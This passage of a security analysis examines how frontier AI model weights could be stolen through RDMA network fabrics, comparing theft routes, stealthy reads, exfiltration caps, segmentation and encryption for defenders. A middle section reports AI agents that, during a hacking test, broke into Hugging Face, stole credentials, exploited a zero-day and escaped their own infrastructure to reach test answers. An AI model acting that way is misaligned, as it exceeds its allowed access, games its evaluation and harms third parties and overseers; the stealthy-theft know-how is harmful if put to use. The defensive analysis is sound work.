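The argument that RDMA adds little is weakest when the intruder has compromised only a program with few rights, such as a monitoring tool that runs under its own account on a training node. The operating system should stop that tool from reading the training job's memory or its storage credentials, so nearly every simpler route to the weights requires the intruder to gain more rights first.

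RDMA might let the intruder avoid having to become an administrator. If the tool could connect to a shared checkpoint cache that has the weaknesses ReDMArk exploited, the intruder could obtain weights without triggering security software that monitors for sudden changes in a program's rights.

The usual conditions for an unauthorised read still apply. An operator can also make such a read harder by blocking programs that don't need the RDMA card from accessing it.

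The intruder could also try to become an administrator. RAND gives attackers at OC3 and above a more than 80 per cent chance of expanding their illegitimate access at a company at SL1. Less capable attackers would fail more often, but they would probably struggle even more with RDMA, which requires knowledge that few people have. RDMA is therefore most likely to help a skilled attacker on a node whose defences make it difficult or risky to gain more rights.

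### The routes side by side

The table compares these routes. "Sourced" means a named work supports the entry, and "judged" means the entry is an inference from how such systems generally work. Most entries are judged because nobody has published a direct comparison.

| Route | Access needed | Share of the model | Skill | Reliability | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a node's own memory | Administrator on a node that runs the model (judged) | A small slice to the whole model (judged) | Moderate (judged) | High without confidential computing (judged) | Low to moderate (judged) |
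| Copying a checkpoint | An identity that can read checkpoint storage (judged) | The whole model (sourced: Foundation for American Innovation) | Low once the intruder has the identity (judged) | High (judged) | Moderate, or high with good logging (judged) |
| Using the management plane | Control of orchestration, firmware or server controllers (judged) | Potentially the whole model (judged) | High (judged) | High once the intruder has control (judged) | Moderate (judged) |
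| Gaining administrator rights first | An ordinary process (judged) | Depends on the new rights (judged) | Moderate to high (judged) | Scores 2 for OC1 and 5 from OC3 upwards (sourced: RAND) | Moderate (judged) |
| RDMA reads with the job's own keys | Control of a process in the job, or of its node (judged) | Whatever the peers expose for reading (judged) | High (judged) | Unknown (judged) | Low, since the target's software has no record of the reads (sourced: ReDMArk) |
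| Unauthorised RDMA reads from an ordinary process | An ordinary account and a suitable shared service (sourced: ReDMArk) | Unknown, perhaps none (judged) | High (judged) | Low (judged) | Low if a read succeeds, higher if guesses fail (judged) |

RDMA's clearest advantage, shown in the last column, is that a one-sided read leaves no record of who read the data, whereas storage systems commonly log who read a file. An intruder who already had checkpoint access might therefore still prefer RDMA, but only if the storage logs were good and someone looked at them.

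RDMA's advantage in stealth may be smaller than it appears. Checkpoint reads are routine in a training cluster, so one more may not stand out. Reading local memory as an administrator can also be fairly quiet. The intruder also has to get the copy out of the cluster, and limits on outbound traffic apply equally however the weights were obtained.

### What intruders have done

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed a break-in that stole a frontier model's weights, and no publicly known incident appears to have involved an RDMA memory attack. The one or two irreversible leaks that RAND counts involved a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak seems to have required an attack on a cluster. Meta had been sharing its model with researchers on request, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early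 access.

Thiergart gives another example, an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. The case fits the same pattern of insiders taking what their jobs already let them reach, although the documents weren't weights.

The most detailed recent account of an intrusion into AI infrastructure comes from Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, many of them open to anyone. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to exploit flaws in its dataset-processing software and run code on one machine. They then gained control of that machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

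The agents were in a similar position to the ordinary process described above. They had code running inside the infrastructure and gained the further access they needed by escalating their privileges and taking credentials. Hugging Face describes no use of RDMA.

The agents were not trying to steal a frontier model. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that, according to OpenAI, its models were taking a test of their hacking ability and went looking for the answers. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with such tests. The models on Hugging Face's public platform were unaffected.

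OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. They exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure to get internet access, and ITPro reports that one of these was a zero-day in software for installing packages.

The incident is decent evidence that an intruder inside AI infrastructure can gain extensive access by conventional means. It is much weaker evidence about whether an RDMA attack would have worked, because the agents were looking for test answers in a database and had no reason to read accelerator memory. It is also unclear whether the machines they controlled were on an RDMA fabric.

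The incident also makes some of RAND's 2024 scores look dated. RAND gave OC1 attackers a score of 1 for finding and exploiting a zero-day, but OpenAI's models found and exploited at least one without a human directing the attack. Those models had reduced safeguards and were not available to amateurs. If similar abilities spread, though, less skilled attackers could attempt what once needed a team of specialists.

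Much of the difficulty of an RDMA memory attack lies in understanding how a particular developer's software arranges its memory. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log, and an automated attacker that persistent might be able to work this out. But the same attacker would also get better at finding credentials and gaining administrator rights, so RDMA would not necessarily become more attractive by comparison.

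### A rival may not need the weights

Attackers who want a model's abilities more than the model itself can use distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI said that China-based AI companies were distilling US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

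Distillation doesn't require breaking into the cluster. A rival needs enough access to the model to collect its answers, and the computing power and expertise to train its own model on them. The resulting model only approximates the original, and the developer may detect the unusual use and close the accounts.

RAND scored distillation at 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 for OC5, but cautioned that this type of attack could change very rapidly. The agencies' warning suggests the scores may now be too low, though it does not show how closely a distilled model can match the original.

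Distillation probably reduces the demand for stolen weights among commercial rivals. A company that wants a competitive product might accept an imperfect imitation instead of attempting a difficult and risky break-in. Distillation is less useful to someone who needs the exact model, for example to search it for weaknesses. Someone who steals the full weights can also remove the safety training and keep the model's other abilities, which Thiergart considers worse than the loss of intellectual property. State attackers, who are among the most likely to have the skills for an RDMA attack, may want the weights for reasons like these.

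### Why the record may mislead

Public incidents are a biased sample of attacks. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time) go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the public never hears about the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they know of. RAND concludes that estimates based only on detected operations would systematically understate the most advanced methods.

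The bias may be especially strong for RDMA, because credential theft often leaves records that investigators can find later, while a successful one-sided read leaves few. Even if attackers had used both methods equally often, most publicly known cases would involve credential theft. This makes the lack of reported RDMA thefts weak evidence against them, but it gives no reason to think any have happened. The comparison of routes still suggests that most intruders would not need RDMA to steal the weights.

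A better reason to take RDMA attacks seriously is that as developers protect checkpoints, restrict administrators and monitor for stolen credentials, the common routes succeed less often and rare ones account for more of the remaining risk. As an invented example, suppose an intruder with a foothold has a 60 per cent chance of success with stolen credentials, 50 per cent by gaining administrator rights and 5 per cent through RDMA. If the intruder can try all three and the chances are independent, the overall chance of success is 81 per cent, compared with 80 per cent without RDMA.

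Now suppose that the developer cuts the chances for credentials and administrator rights to 5 per cent each and leaves the chance for RDMA unchanged. The overall chance falls sharply, to about 14 per cent. RDMA adds about 4.5 points of that, or almost a third of the remaining risk. It adds more points than before because the other routes now fail more often, which leaves more cases where only RDMA succeeds.

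The calculation assumes the intruder already has a foothold. But many of the same measures would also keep intruders off the nodes from which they could attempt an RDMA attack, so the real increase would probably be smaller. The first set of numbers is the better guide for a developer that still has loosely controlled checkpoints or weights on laptops, and such a developer should fix those problems before working on the fabric.

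## Would RDMA access be enough to take out a whole model?

RDMA access would usually not be enough to take out a whole model. Reading the weights is only the second of RAND's three steps, and a thief who has read all the weights still has to get the copy past the developer's outer defences. The thief may also have only part of the model, because developers split large models across many machines.

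### How much of a model one machine holds

Developers split models in several ways, often in combination. They can give each server a block of consecutive layers, or divide every layer so that each accelerator holds a strip of it. Many large models also contain experts, which are parallel sub-networks, and each token uses only a few of them. Developers can put different experts on different machines.

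When a model is split across machines, an intruder who copies one machine's memory gets only the part stored there. That part might be a dozen middle layers or a slice of every layer, and neither is enough to run the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a partial theft is far less valuable than a full one. This is reasonable for a thief who wants to run the model, though a rival developer might still learn something from a fraction of the weights, such as the dimensions of the layers.

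To get the whole model, the intruder needs to be able to read the memory of at least one machine holding each part. If the operator serves many identical copies of the model, the parts can come from different copies. The intruder then has to work out which regions of memory hold weights, where in the model each one belongs and what number format it uses.

Defenders could try to make that assembly harder. Brown and colleagues tested a scheme in which the server regularly changes the weights without changing what the model does. Attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, depend only on the product of two matrices, so the server can transform one matrix and apply the inverse transformation to the other without changing the scores. Fragments copied before a change then won't fit with fragments copied after it.

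The scheme was fairly weak. An attacker who has both matrices from the same moment can compute their product, which never changes, and use it to help convert fragments to a common form. Brown and colleagues recovered a useful layer this way with little computation, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.

Splitting a model across servers gives no protection when a single server holds a complete running copy. Serving machines also have to send answers to users, so they have some route out of the cluster, however indirect.

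### How long the copy takes to leave

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 400 gigabits per second inside the fabric could move it in 20 seconds. An outbound link of 1 gigabit per second would need about 2.2 hours, and one of 1 megabit per second about 93 days. These times are calculated from the link speeds, not measured.

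The model's size depends on how many bits the developer uses for each parameter. The table gives transfer times for the same model in different formats, ignoring overheads and other traffic.

| Version of the model | Size | Read inside the fabric at 400 Gb/s | Sent out at 1 Gb/s | Sent out at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 2 TB | 40 seconds | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 8 bits per parameter | 1 TB | 20 seconds | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
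| 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 10 seconds | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Compressed by the thief to 1 bit per parameter | 125 GB | 10 to 40 seconds, because the read comes first | 17 minutes | 12 days |

Reading speed inside the fabric is rarely the bottleneck. A thief who read the 1-terabyte model at one per cent of the connection's speed to avoid attention would finish in about 33 minutes, but sending it out at 1 gigabit per second would take 2.2 hours. Speed inside the fabric would matter more to an intruder who expected to lose access within minutes, or who had an outbound link nearly as fast as the fabric.

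The last row of the table reflects the main finding of Brown and colleagues. Ordinary compression must leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues claim that this allows compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss, which would cut the time for a theft from months to days. Their baseline is 16 bits per parameter, so a model already stored at 8 bits would shrink by only half the stated ratio. For example, 16-fold compression takes the 2-terabyte, 16-bit version to 125 gigabytes, which is one-eighth the size of the 1-terabyte, 8-bit version.

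The evidence for such ratios at frontier scale is thin. Brown and colleagues tested accuracy only on models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent when the model was compressed to slightly over one bit per parameter. The larger model's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at about 1.5 bits, but it also got much less retraining, which may explain part of the drop. The 100-fold figure relies mostly on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights changed little under extreme compression, but Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations of its abilities.

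Defenders should still plan for the theft of a much smaller copy than the one they store. They probably can't prevent the compression, since Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to resist it and made the model only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.

### A hard limit on what can leave

Because a model is so large, a developer can protect it by limiting how much data leaves, without knowing how an attacker got in. Greenblatt proposed this in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. In the most extreme version, the limit is so low that an attacker who fully controls the servers still can't get the weights out, but the developer can serve customers normally. Greenblatt was unsure whether this was feasible, but argued that a looser limit would still help because the attacker would need to take over a substantial fraction of the outbound traffic.

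*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) turns the idea into a requirement. The document, a preliminary draft (version 0.1), adds to a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. Under its control on preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10), developers would keep the weights in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated zones for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Hardware would cap how fast data can leave each zone.

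The bandwidth cap is meant to hold even if every other measure fails. Monitoring software can miss a theft, and an intruder with enough privileges can switch it off, but a device that physically can't send more than a set number of bits per second limits the loss in both cases. The cap applies to weights read through RDMA memory attacks or by any other method inside the zone. It doesn't restrict traffic on the fabric, so training can continue at full speed.

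Thiergart and colleagues give no number for the limit, but tell developers to choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the model's size and the expected attackers. How long is acceptable depends heavily on how likely the developer is to detect the theft. Brown and colleagues model detection as a fixed daily probability *p*, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. They assume that *p* is 0.1 per cent, which would give the developer only about a 9 per cent chance of noticing the 93-day theft in the example before it finished. A limit that stretches a theft over three months is therefore not much use to a developer who rarely notices intruders. With a 1 per cent daily probability, the chance of noticing the 93-day theft rises to about 61 per cent, but it falls to about 11 per cent if the thief compresses the model and needs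 only 12 days.

### When the outputs are as large as the model

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that developers need other controls if it doesn't hold for them.

Brown and colleagues' main use case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, where most of the model's work stays inside the company. For the theft of even the compressed 125-gigabyte copy to take a year, such a developer would need to cap outbound data at about 32 kilobits per second. Brown and colleagues count 24,000 bits for a page of plain text, so this cap would let out about 114,000 pages a day. That may be plenty for researchers who read summaries of results, but it would be tight if thousands of AI agents outside the zone depended on the model.

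A popular public service is a much harder case. Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion parameters that sends ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users. That comes to about 3 terabytes a day, so the service would send out as much data as the 3.6-terabyte model contains in little more than a day. If each user also received one image a day, the outbound traffic would be about 50 times larger. Spreading the service over many sites would allow a lower cap at each one, but probably not one low enough to rule out theft altogether.

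Developers can reduce how much data needs to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, and moving data-intensive systems into the zone. The most capable model could also send out only high-level plans for experiments, which weaker models outside the zone would run.

Text also compresses better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that defenders could use this to set stricter limits with less effect on legitimate users. It also sketches a more radical design, in which the strongest model only answers a weaker model's questions, using a restricted number of bits, and the weaker model writes the text that the user sees. The weaker model would be outside the strict limit and so easier to steal, but it would also be less valuable.

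### What the cap misses, and what it costs

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold one terabyte. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker is not a physical insider. Thiergart and colleagues address it through staff vetting, controlled entry and a rule that two people must be present in the most sensitive areas. Their claim that the cap holds when everything else fails is therefore true only for theft over the network.

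The cap may also make physical transfers more common. Under the draft standard, anything too large for the outbound limit has to be moved on encrypted physical media, so staff would routinely carry drives full of weights between sites. A stolen drive is little use without the key, but the developer has to protect the keys and keep track of every drive.

Limiting how fast data can leave the zone doesn't protect copies outside it, such as a checkpoint on a researcher's laptop. It doesn't protect small secrets either. Ten megabytes of training code could be worth a great deal to a rival, and would take 80 seconds to send out at 1 megabit per second. An intruder who wants to sabotage the model, or use it where it is, also doesn't need to move much data.

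The largest operational burden probably falls on developers who train one model across several sites. Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility and can't have a direct network connection to another. Training across sites normally involves exchanging large amounts of data as the weights change, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it may be infeasible under their rules. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could instead synchronise their updates once a day using physical media. Their open questions include whether long-distance connections could ever be secure enough against state attackers to make this unnecessary.

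The cap would also slow routine work. At 1 megabit per second, sending a new 1-terabyte model to another data centre would take at least three months, so the developer would have to use a courier. Researchers who study the model's internals would have to work inside the zone or make do with small extracts.

### What Anthropic says it has done

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had "implemented preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. The controls were part of ASL-3, a stricter set of protections that it introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had significantly compromised its other systems. It also reported that setting the limits had been useful in forcing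 it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put these controls first in a list of notable security measures and said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". This claim is weaker than the goal Anthropic set in 2025, and the company repeated the claim almost word for word in an April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. Publishing the actual limits would help attackers, and Anthropic has not done so, which means outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

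Anthropic also intends ASL-3 to stop only some attackers, including most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It excludes states that can build novel attacks from undiscovered flaws, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. These excluded groups are among the most likely to manage an RDMA memory attack. A bandwidth limit would still slow them down, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole would keep the weights from them.

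Anthropic's plans for stronger isolation have changed during 2026. In May, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and had put less work into corresponding physical security. It now plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

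## How do segmentation and encryption change the risk?

Segmentation stops unrelated machines from sending requests to the machines that hold a model. Encryption stops someone who taps a cable from reading the traffic, and authentication stops many forged packets. These measures limit what an attacker can do from outside the job that runs the model, such as from a co-tenant's server. They do little against a compromised machine inside the job, because the model can't run unless that machine exchanges data with its peers.

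### Ways to divide a fabric

An RDMA read needs a network route to its target. If the operator divides the fabric so that packets can't cross between segments, an attacker in one segment can't read memory in another, even with a valid remote key.

On InfiniBand, operators divide the fabric into partitions. Each packet carries a 16-bit partition key, in which 15 bits identify the partition and the remaining bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. According to NVIDIA's security guidelines, full members can exchange packets with everyone in the partition, but limited members only with full members. The fabric manager writes a list of permitted keys into each network card and, if the operator enables this, into the neighbouring switch port. The card or switch drops any packet whose key is not on its list.

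The partition key travels unencrypted in every packet, so it isn't secret. The protection comes from the lists, because an intruder who learns another partition's key gains nothing if that key isn't on the nearest switch port's list. The switch's check matters more than the card's, because the card sits in a server that the intruder may control.

Oracle's network cards load only firmware with a valid signature, so a customer with administrator (root) rights cannot replace the software that checks partition keys. Its switches check packets when they arrive from a server and again before they leave for one. Oracle has also set up alerts for packets dropped because of a wrong key.

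Limited membership is useful for shared services. If a storage server is a full member and its clients are limited members, every client can reach the storage but not the other clients. A training job can't use this protection internally because two limited members can't communicate. If every machine in the job exchanges data with every other, at most one can be a limited member.

On RoCE, operators can divide the Ethernet network into virtual networks (VLANs) by labelling its traffic. In Oracle's RoCE clusters, a server cannot access the back-end fabric until it authenticates through 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a network. Oracle then configures the server's switch port for that server's cluster. Neither step relies on software that the customer controls.

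Ethernet switches can enforce segmentation in the network, as Oracle's do. NVIDIA's blog post *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* therefore overstates the difference when it calls VLANs "software constructs" and says InfiniBand partitions are stronger because silicon enforces them. InfiniBand also lacks 802.1X-style admission, and its fabric manager has to communicate with customers' cards over the same fabric it manages.

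A developer could instead give its most sensitive machines their own switches and cables. A mistake in a list of keys couldn't then join the two fabrics. But the developer couldn't move accelerators between jobs on different fabrics without rewiring them, and some would probably sit idle. The two fabrics might also still share storage or management systems.

A single-tenant cluster has no co-tenants, but it does not separate the developer's research jobs from its best model. The developer still needs partitions or separate fabrics within the cluster.

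### An example with three groups

Suppose a cloud operator's network fabric connects 1,000 servers. An AI developer uses 16 of them to serve its best model, which is split across all 16, and another 200 for a research job on a small experimental model. Another customer rents the remaining 784 and has administrator rights on them. An intruder has broken into the research job through a malicious software package.

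On a flat fabric, which has no internal boundaries, each serving machine can receive packets from 999 other machines. The co-tenant could try to forge requests to that machine, and so could the intruder in the research job after gaining administrator access. Either attacker would still need a usable connection, a valid key and registered memory that contains weights.

Now suppose the operator puts the three groups in separate partitions and its switches enforce the boundaries. The first switch drops any packets the co-tenant or the research job sends to the serving machines, so each serving machine can receive packets from only 15 other machines.

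| Where the intruder is | Flat fabric | Segmented fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant's server | Can send requests to all 16 serving machines | Cannot send requests to any of them |
| Research job | Can send requests to all 16 serving machines | Cannot send requests to any of them, but may reach shared storage |
| One of the serving machines | Can send requests to the other 15 and read its own part of the model | No change |
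| Fabric manager | Already has routes to the serving machines | Could remove the boundaries |

Shared storage is a likely gap. If the research job and the serving machines load files from the same storage server, that server must belong to both partitions. It may hold checkpoints, which would make it useful to an intruder even if it passes no packets between the partitions. An intruder who took it over would also control a machine in the serving partition. A developer can close this gap by keeping the best model's weights on storage that research jobs can't reach.

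The third row shows the main limit of segmentation. An administrator on a serving machine can use the connections and keys the machine already has, and the partition must let that traffic through. The operator can make partitions smaller, but the machines that hold one copy of a model must communicate with each other, so a partition around them has to contain the whole copy.

If each server holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its results only to the next server, the operator could give each neighbouring pair its own partition. An intruder on a server in the middle of the chain could then reach two peers instead of 15. If those peers exposed their weights for reading, the intruder could get three of the 16 blocks, or about 19 per cent of the model. These smaller partitions would be harder to manage, and they wouldn't work for jobs in which every server needs slices from every other.

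### Who can redraw the boundaries

Partitions are only as secure as the fabric manager, because it assigns machines to them. An attacker could try to impersonate the manager, take control of it or give it a false identity for a machine.

To prevent impersonation, the real manager gives each device a management key, a 64-bit number that must accompany any command to change the device's settings. Oracle says most InfiniBand installations use one key for the whole fabric. An attacker who learned that key could use it on every device. Oracle instead gives each device a different key and changes the keys daily. A separate key protects the handover between a manager and its standby. NVIDIA also lets operators list the machines that may act as managers.

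These protections can weaken if the manager stops responding. If an InfiniBand device reports a wrong key and the manager doesn't reply within a set time, a recovery feature lets the device drop its management key. This lets a replacement manager take over after a failure, but it could also help an impostor. Operators can prevent the device from dropping its key this way by setting the time to infinite. Oracle also uses a firewall in the card's firmware to stop customers' servers from sending the commands a manager uses. Oracle locks this setting before handing over the server, so root access is not enough to change it.

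An attacker could also try to deceive the manager, which assigns machines to partitions by their GUIDs, 64-bit identifiers stored on the cards. In its blog post, NVIDIA describes GUIDs as hard-coded and says this makes spoofing "nearly impossible", but it warns in its security guidelines that an untrusted card could report a false GUID. Oracle found that a customer with root access could change one.

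If two cards report the same GUID, the manager may disable both, including the one that belongs to an innocent customer. Both companies recommend a fixed map of the fabric that lists which GUID belongs at which switch port. The manager can then reject a card that reports a GUID from the wrong port. Oracle records the GUIDs when the racks are tested at the factory and generates the map automatically. The defence depends on an accurate map, so the operator has to update it whenever someone replaces a part.

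None of this stops an attacker who controls the real manager, since that attacker already has the management keys. The systems that send changes to the manager are just as sensitive. Oracle's control system sends it partition changes and periodically compares the manager's settings with its own records. This should catch a change that an attacker makes only in the manager, but it would miss a malicious change sent through the control system, because the settings would match the records.

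### What NVIDIA means by keys that hold against root

NVIDIA says in a blog post that network cards and switches enforce InfiniBand's keys in hardware, "meaning even root access on a compromised server can't override them". Academic researchers have found that attackers can get past RDMA's keys. Both claims can be true because they concern different keys and different ways of getting past them.

NVIDIA's claim covers management keys, partition keys, the local and remote keys that protect memory, and a key for a simpler type of connection. The claim is about an attacker with root access to one server who tries to switch off or ignore a check.

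ReDMArk and NeVerMore describe attackers who pass the check by presenting keys or connection numbers they have predicted. Neither study appears to have shown an attacker crossing a partition that the switches enforced.

| Key | What root on one server should not be able to do | What may still be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Management key | Change the fabric settings of other devices | Change them after taking over the fabric manager |
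| Partition key | Send packets into another partition, if switches enforce the boundary | Send packets to machines in its own partition |
| Remote key | Switch off the check in another machine's card | Pass the check with a key that the attacker guessed, stole or found on the server |

The last entry matters most for weight theft. If the compromised server belongs to the job, its peers may already have sent it valid remote keys, and better hardware enforcement would not stop it from using them. NVIDIA's claim is fairly convincing for the boundary around a job, if the operator has turned on the protections the company recommends. It has little bearing on what one member of the job can read from another.

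### Encrypting the fabric

In a blog post, NVIDIA describes InfiniBand's lack of encryption as a choice made for speed, since encrypting every byte can slow a network. The main standards for encrypting fabric traffic were designed for Ethernet or internet packets, so operators of RoCE and newer Ethernet fabrics have more encryption options than InfiniBand operators.

**MACsec** encrypts traffic on a single link between two devices. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* explains that each device along the way decrypts the traffic, so the operator has to trust all of them. MACsec protects against a tap on the cable but not against a compromised switch. It also does little against a known server that forges packets, because the server's link is legitimate and the switch would re-encrypt the forged packets and forward them.

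**IPsec** can encrypt traffic from one server to another, so a compromised switch between them exposes only encrypted data. Another server can't easily forge packets without the keys. But IPsec doesn't distinguish between jobs or users on the same server, and NeVerMore sent forged requests through an IPsec connection by sharing the victim's network card.

Google developed the **PSP** protocol for traffic inside its own data centres and published the specification in 2022. PSP encrypts traffic between endpoints and can use a different key for each connection. It should therefore protect against network taps, compromised switches and attackers who try to forge packets without the right key. It is unclear how much of Google's traffic between accelerators PSP protects.

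**Ultra Ethernet** is a new Ethernet standard for AI and scientific computing, and its designers drew on ReDMArk, sRDMA and PSP. Its security layer, the Transport Security Subsystem (TSS), groups machines into secure domains. According to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), a domain can cover one or more jobs, and its data is isolated from other domains. Each packet carries a 16-byte authentication tag, so the receiving card can detect whether the packet was forged or changed in transit. The protocol also sets starting sequence numbers so that an attacker can't replay recorded packets.

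TSS treats switches as untrusted, but switches still have to mark packets when the network is congested, so TSS leaves those marks unauthenticated. Operators can also leave some headers unencrypted to make the network easier to monitor, but eavesdroppers can then see more.

All members of a secure domain hold the same basic key. This makes large jobs easier to run because the machines don't need a separate secret for every pair. But an intruder who extracted the key from one member could read traffic between the others and might be able to impersonate them. Keeping the key inside the network card, out of reach of the server's administrator, would make it much harder to extract. TSS allows between 2^27 and about 2^34.5 packets per key, depending on the security assumptions, and provides ways to change keys during a job. One card sending 4-kilobyte packets at 400 gigabits per second would reach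 the lower limit in about 11 seconds and the upper one in 33 minutes.

The table compares what each protocol stops. "Authorised machine" means one that legitimately belongs to the job but that an intruder has compromised.

| Protocol | Wire tap | Impersonator | Authorised machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Stops it on the encrypted link | Stops an unknown device on that link, but not a forging server elsewhere on the network | Does not stop it |
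| IPsec | Stops it between the endpoints | Stops another server without the keys, but not always another user of the same card | Does not stop it |
| PSP | Stops it between the endpoints | Stops a machine without the connection's key | Does not stop it |
| Ultra Ethernet TSS | Stops it for the parts of the packet that the operator encrypts | Stops machines outside the domain; protection inside it depends on how well cards guard the shared key | Does not stop it |

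The last column is the same for every protocol because encryption protects data only between the two ends. A compromised member of the job sends a properly encrypted request, and its network card decrypts the weights when they arrive. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* acknowledges that TSS does not control how the network card interacts with the server's memory, and recommends combining TSS with other protections that do.

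### What is in use, and what it costs

MACsec and IPsec are long-established encryption protocols. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* describes MACsec as protecting long-distance links and connections between data centres, and IPsec as protecting RoCE, virtual networks and control traffic. It does not report how many AI clusters encrypt their back-end fabrics. Oracle's description of its InfiniBand security does not mention encrypting customers' traffic.

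Ultra Ethernet is much newer. Its first specification appeared in June 2025, and its designers expected products within months. TSS is optional, so an operator that buys Ultra Ethernet equipment may not encrypt anything. Semiconductor Engineering's article advertises TSS designs from Rambus, for chip makers to build into their products, that run at up to 1.6 terabits per second. The quoted speed was not measured in a working cluster.

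The overhead of encryption depends mainly on which hardware does it. *RoCE BALBOA* measured about 3,600 megabytes per second when a server's main processor encrypted large RDMA transfers in software. That is about 29 gigabits per second, or 7 per cent of a 400-gigabit link. Encrypting this way would therefore slow a modern training job badly and occupy processors the job may need for other work.

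Encryption is much faster on dedicated hardware. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) cites a test in which a BlueField network card ran IPsec about ten times faster than software did. The research protocol sRDMA also moves the work to the card, where, according to *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024), processors encrypt each message and add a code that proves its origin. But *RoCE BALBOA* reports that recent work on secure RDMA protocols reached only 25 gigabits per second, a sixteenth of the speed of a 400-gigabit link.

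Encrypting in the switch has worked less well so far. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) programmed an Intel Tofino switch to encrypt RDMA traffic. The encrypted traffic reached at most 1.9 gigabits per second, compared with 37.2 for unencrypted RDMA in the same laboratory. The switch had no encryption hardware and had to pass each packet through its circuits ten times for every 16 bytes of data. The team used a weak form of encryption that can reveal repeated patterns, and aimed only to stop passive eavesdropping.

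These results don't establish how much encryption would slow down training for a frontier developer. Most of the measurements come from small tests on hardware much slower than a current AI fabric. Hardware encryption at full speed seems feasible, but even a small delay could matter when thousands of accelerators have to wait for one another. A developer would need to measure the effect on its own training jobs.

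### Checking requests in the switch

Bedrock, a system by Xing and colleagues, instead leaves traffic unencrypted and has a programmable switch inspect each RDMA request. The switch stores which server is attached to each of its ports, so it can drop a packet whose source address belongs to a different server. It can also check whether the requested addresses and operation match the client's permissions, independently of the remote key.

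When the attacker and the victim share a server, their packets arrive at the same switch port, so the switch can't tell them apart by port. Bedrock adds software to the server's operating system that ties each connection to the program that created it. An intruder with administrator access could presumably interfere with that software, so this part of the defence works best against an intruder who controls only an ordinary process.

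The switch can also count how many different remote keys a machine has tried and block the machine after too many failures. That could give defenders a warning they might otherwise miss. NVIDIA's blog post says hardware "silently discards" requests with the wrong remote key, although the company's guidelines say the hardware registers an event when values in a message are wrong.

Bedrock blocked the forgery and access-control attacks in its tests. On average, it increased the time per request by about 3 per cent and reduced throughput by about 1 per cent or less, depending on the workload. The tests used a small RoCE cluster with 25-gigabit cards, and Bedrock does not protect InfiniBand. It also assumes the switches are trustworthy. Xing and colleagues built it on Tofino switches, which Intel has been phasing out, so an operator would probably need to adapt it to other hardware.

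If an intruder controls a member of the job, Bedrock mainly provides a log. The switch records details of each request, but not the data, and sends them to a separate server for analysis. This would remove much of RDMA's stealth advantage, because reads that the target's software can't see would appear in the log. Defenders would still have to recognise the theft among huge numbers of legitimate reads.

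### How far confidential computing reaches

Confidential computing protects weights in places that fabric encryption does not. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how it works on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators. The hardware encrypts transfers between the main processor and the GPU, as well as NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same protected domain. Access controls keep the cloud operator's software from reading HBM, but the weights stored there remain unencrypted.

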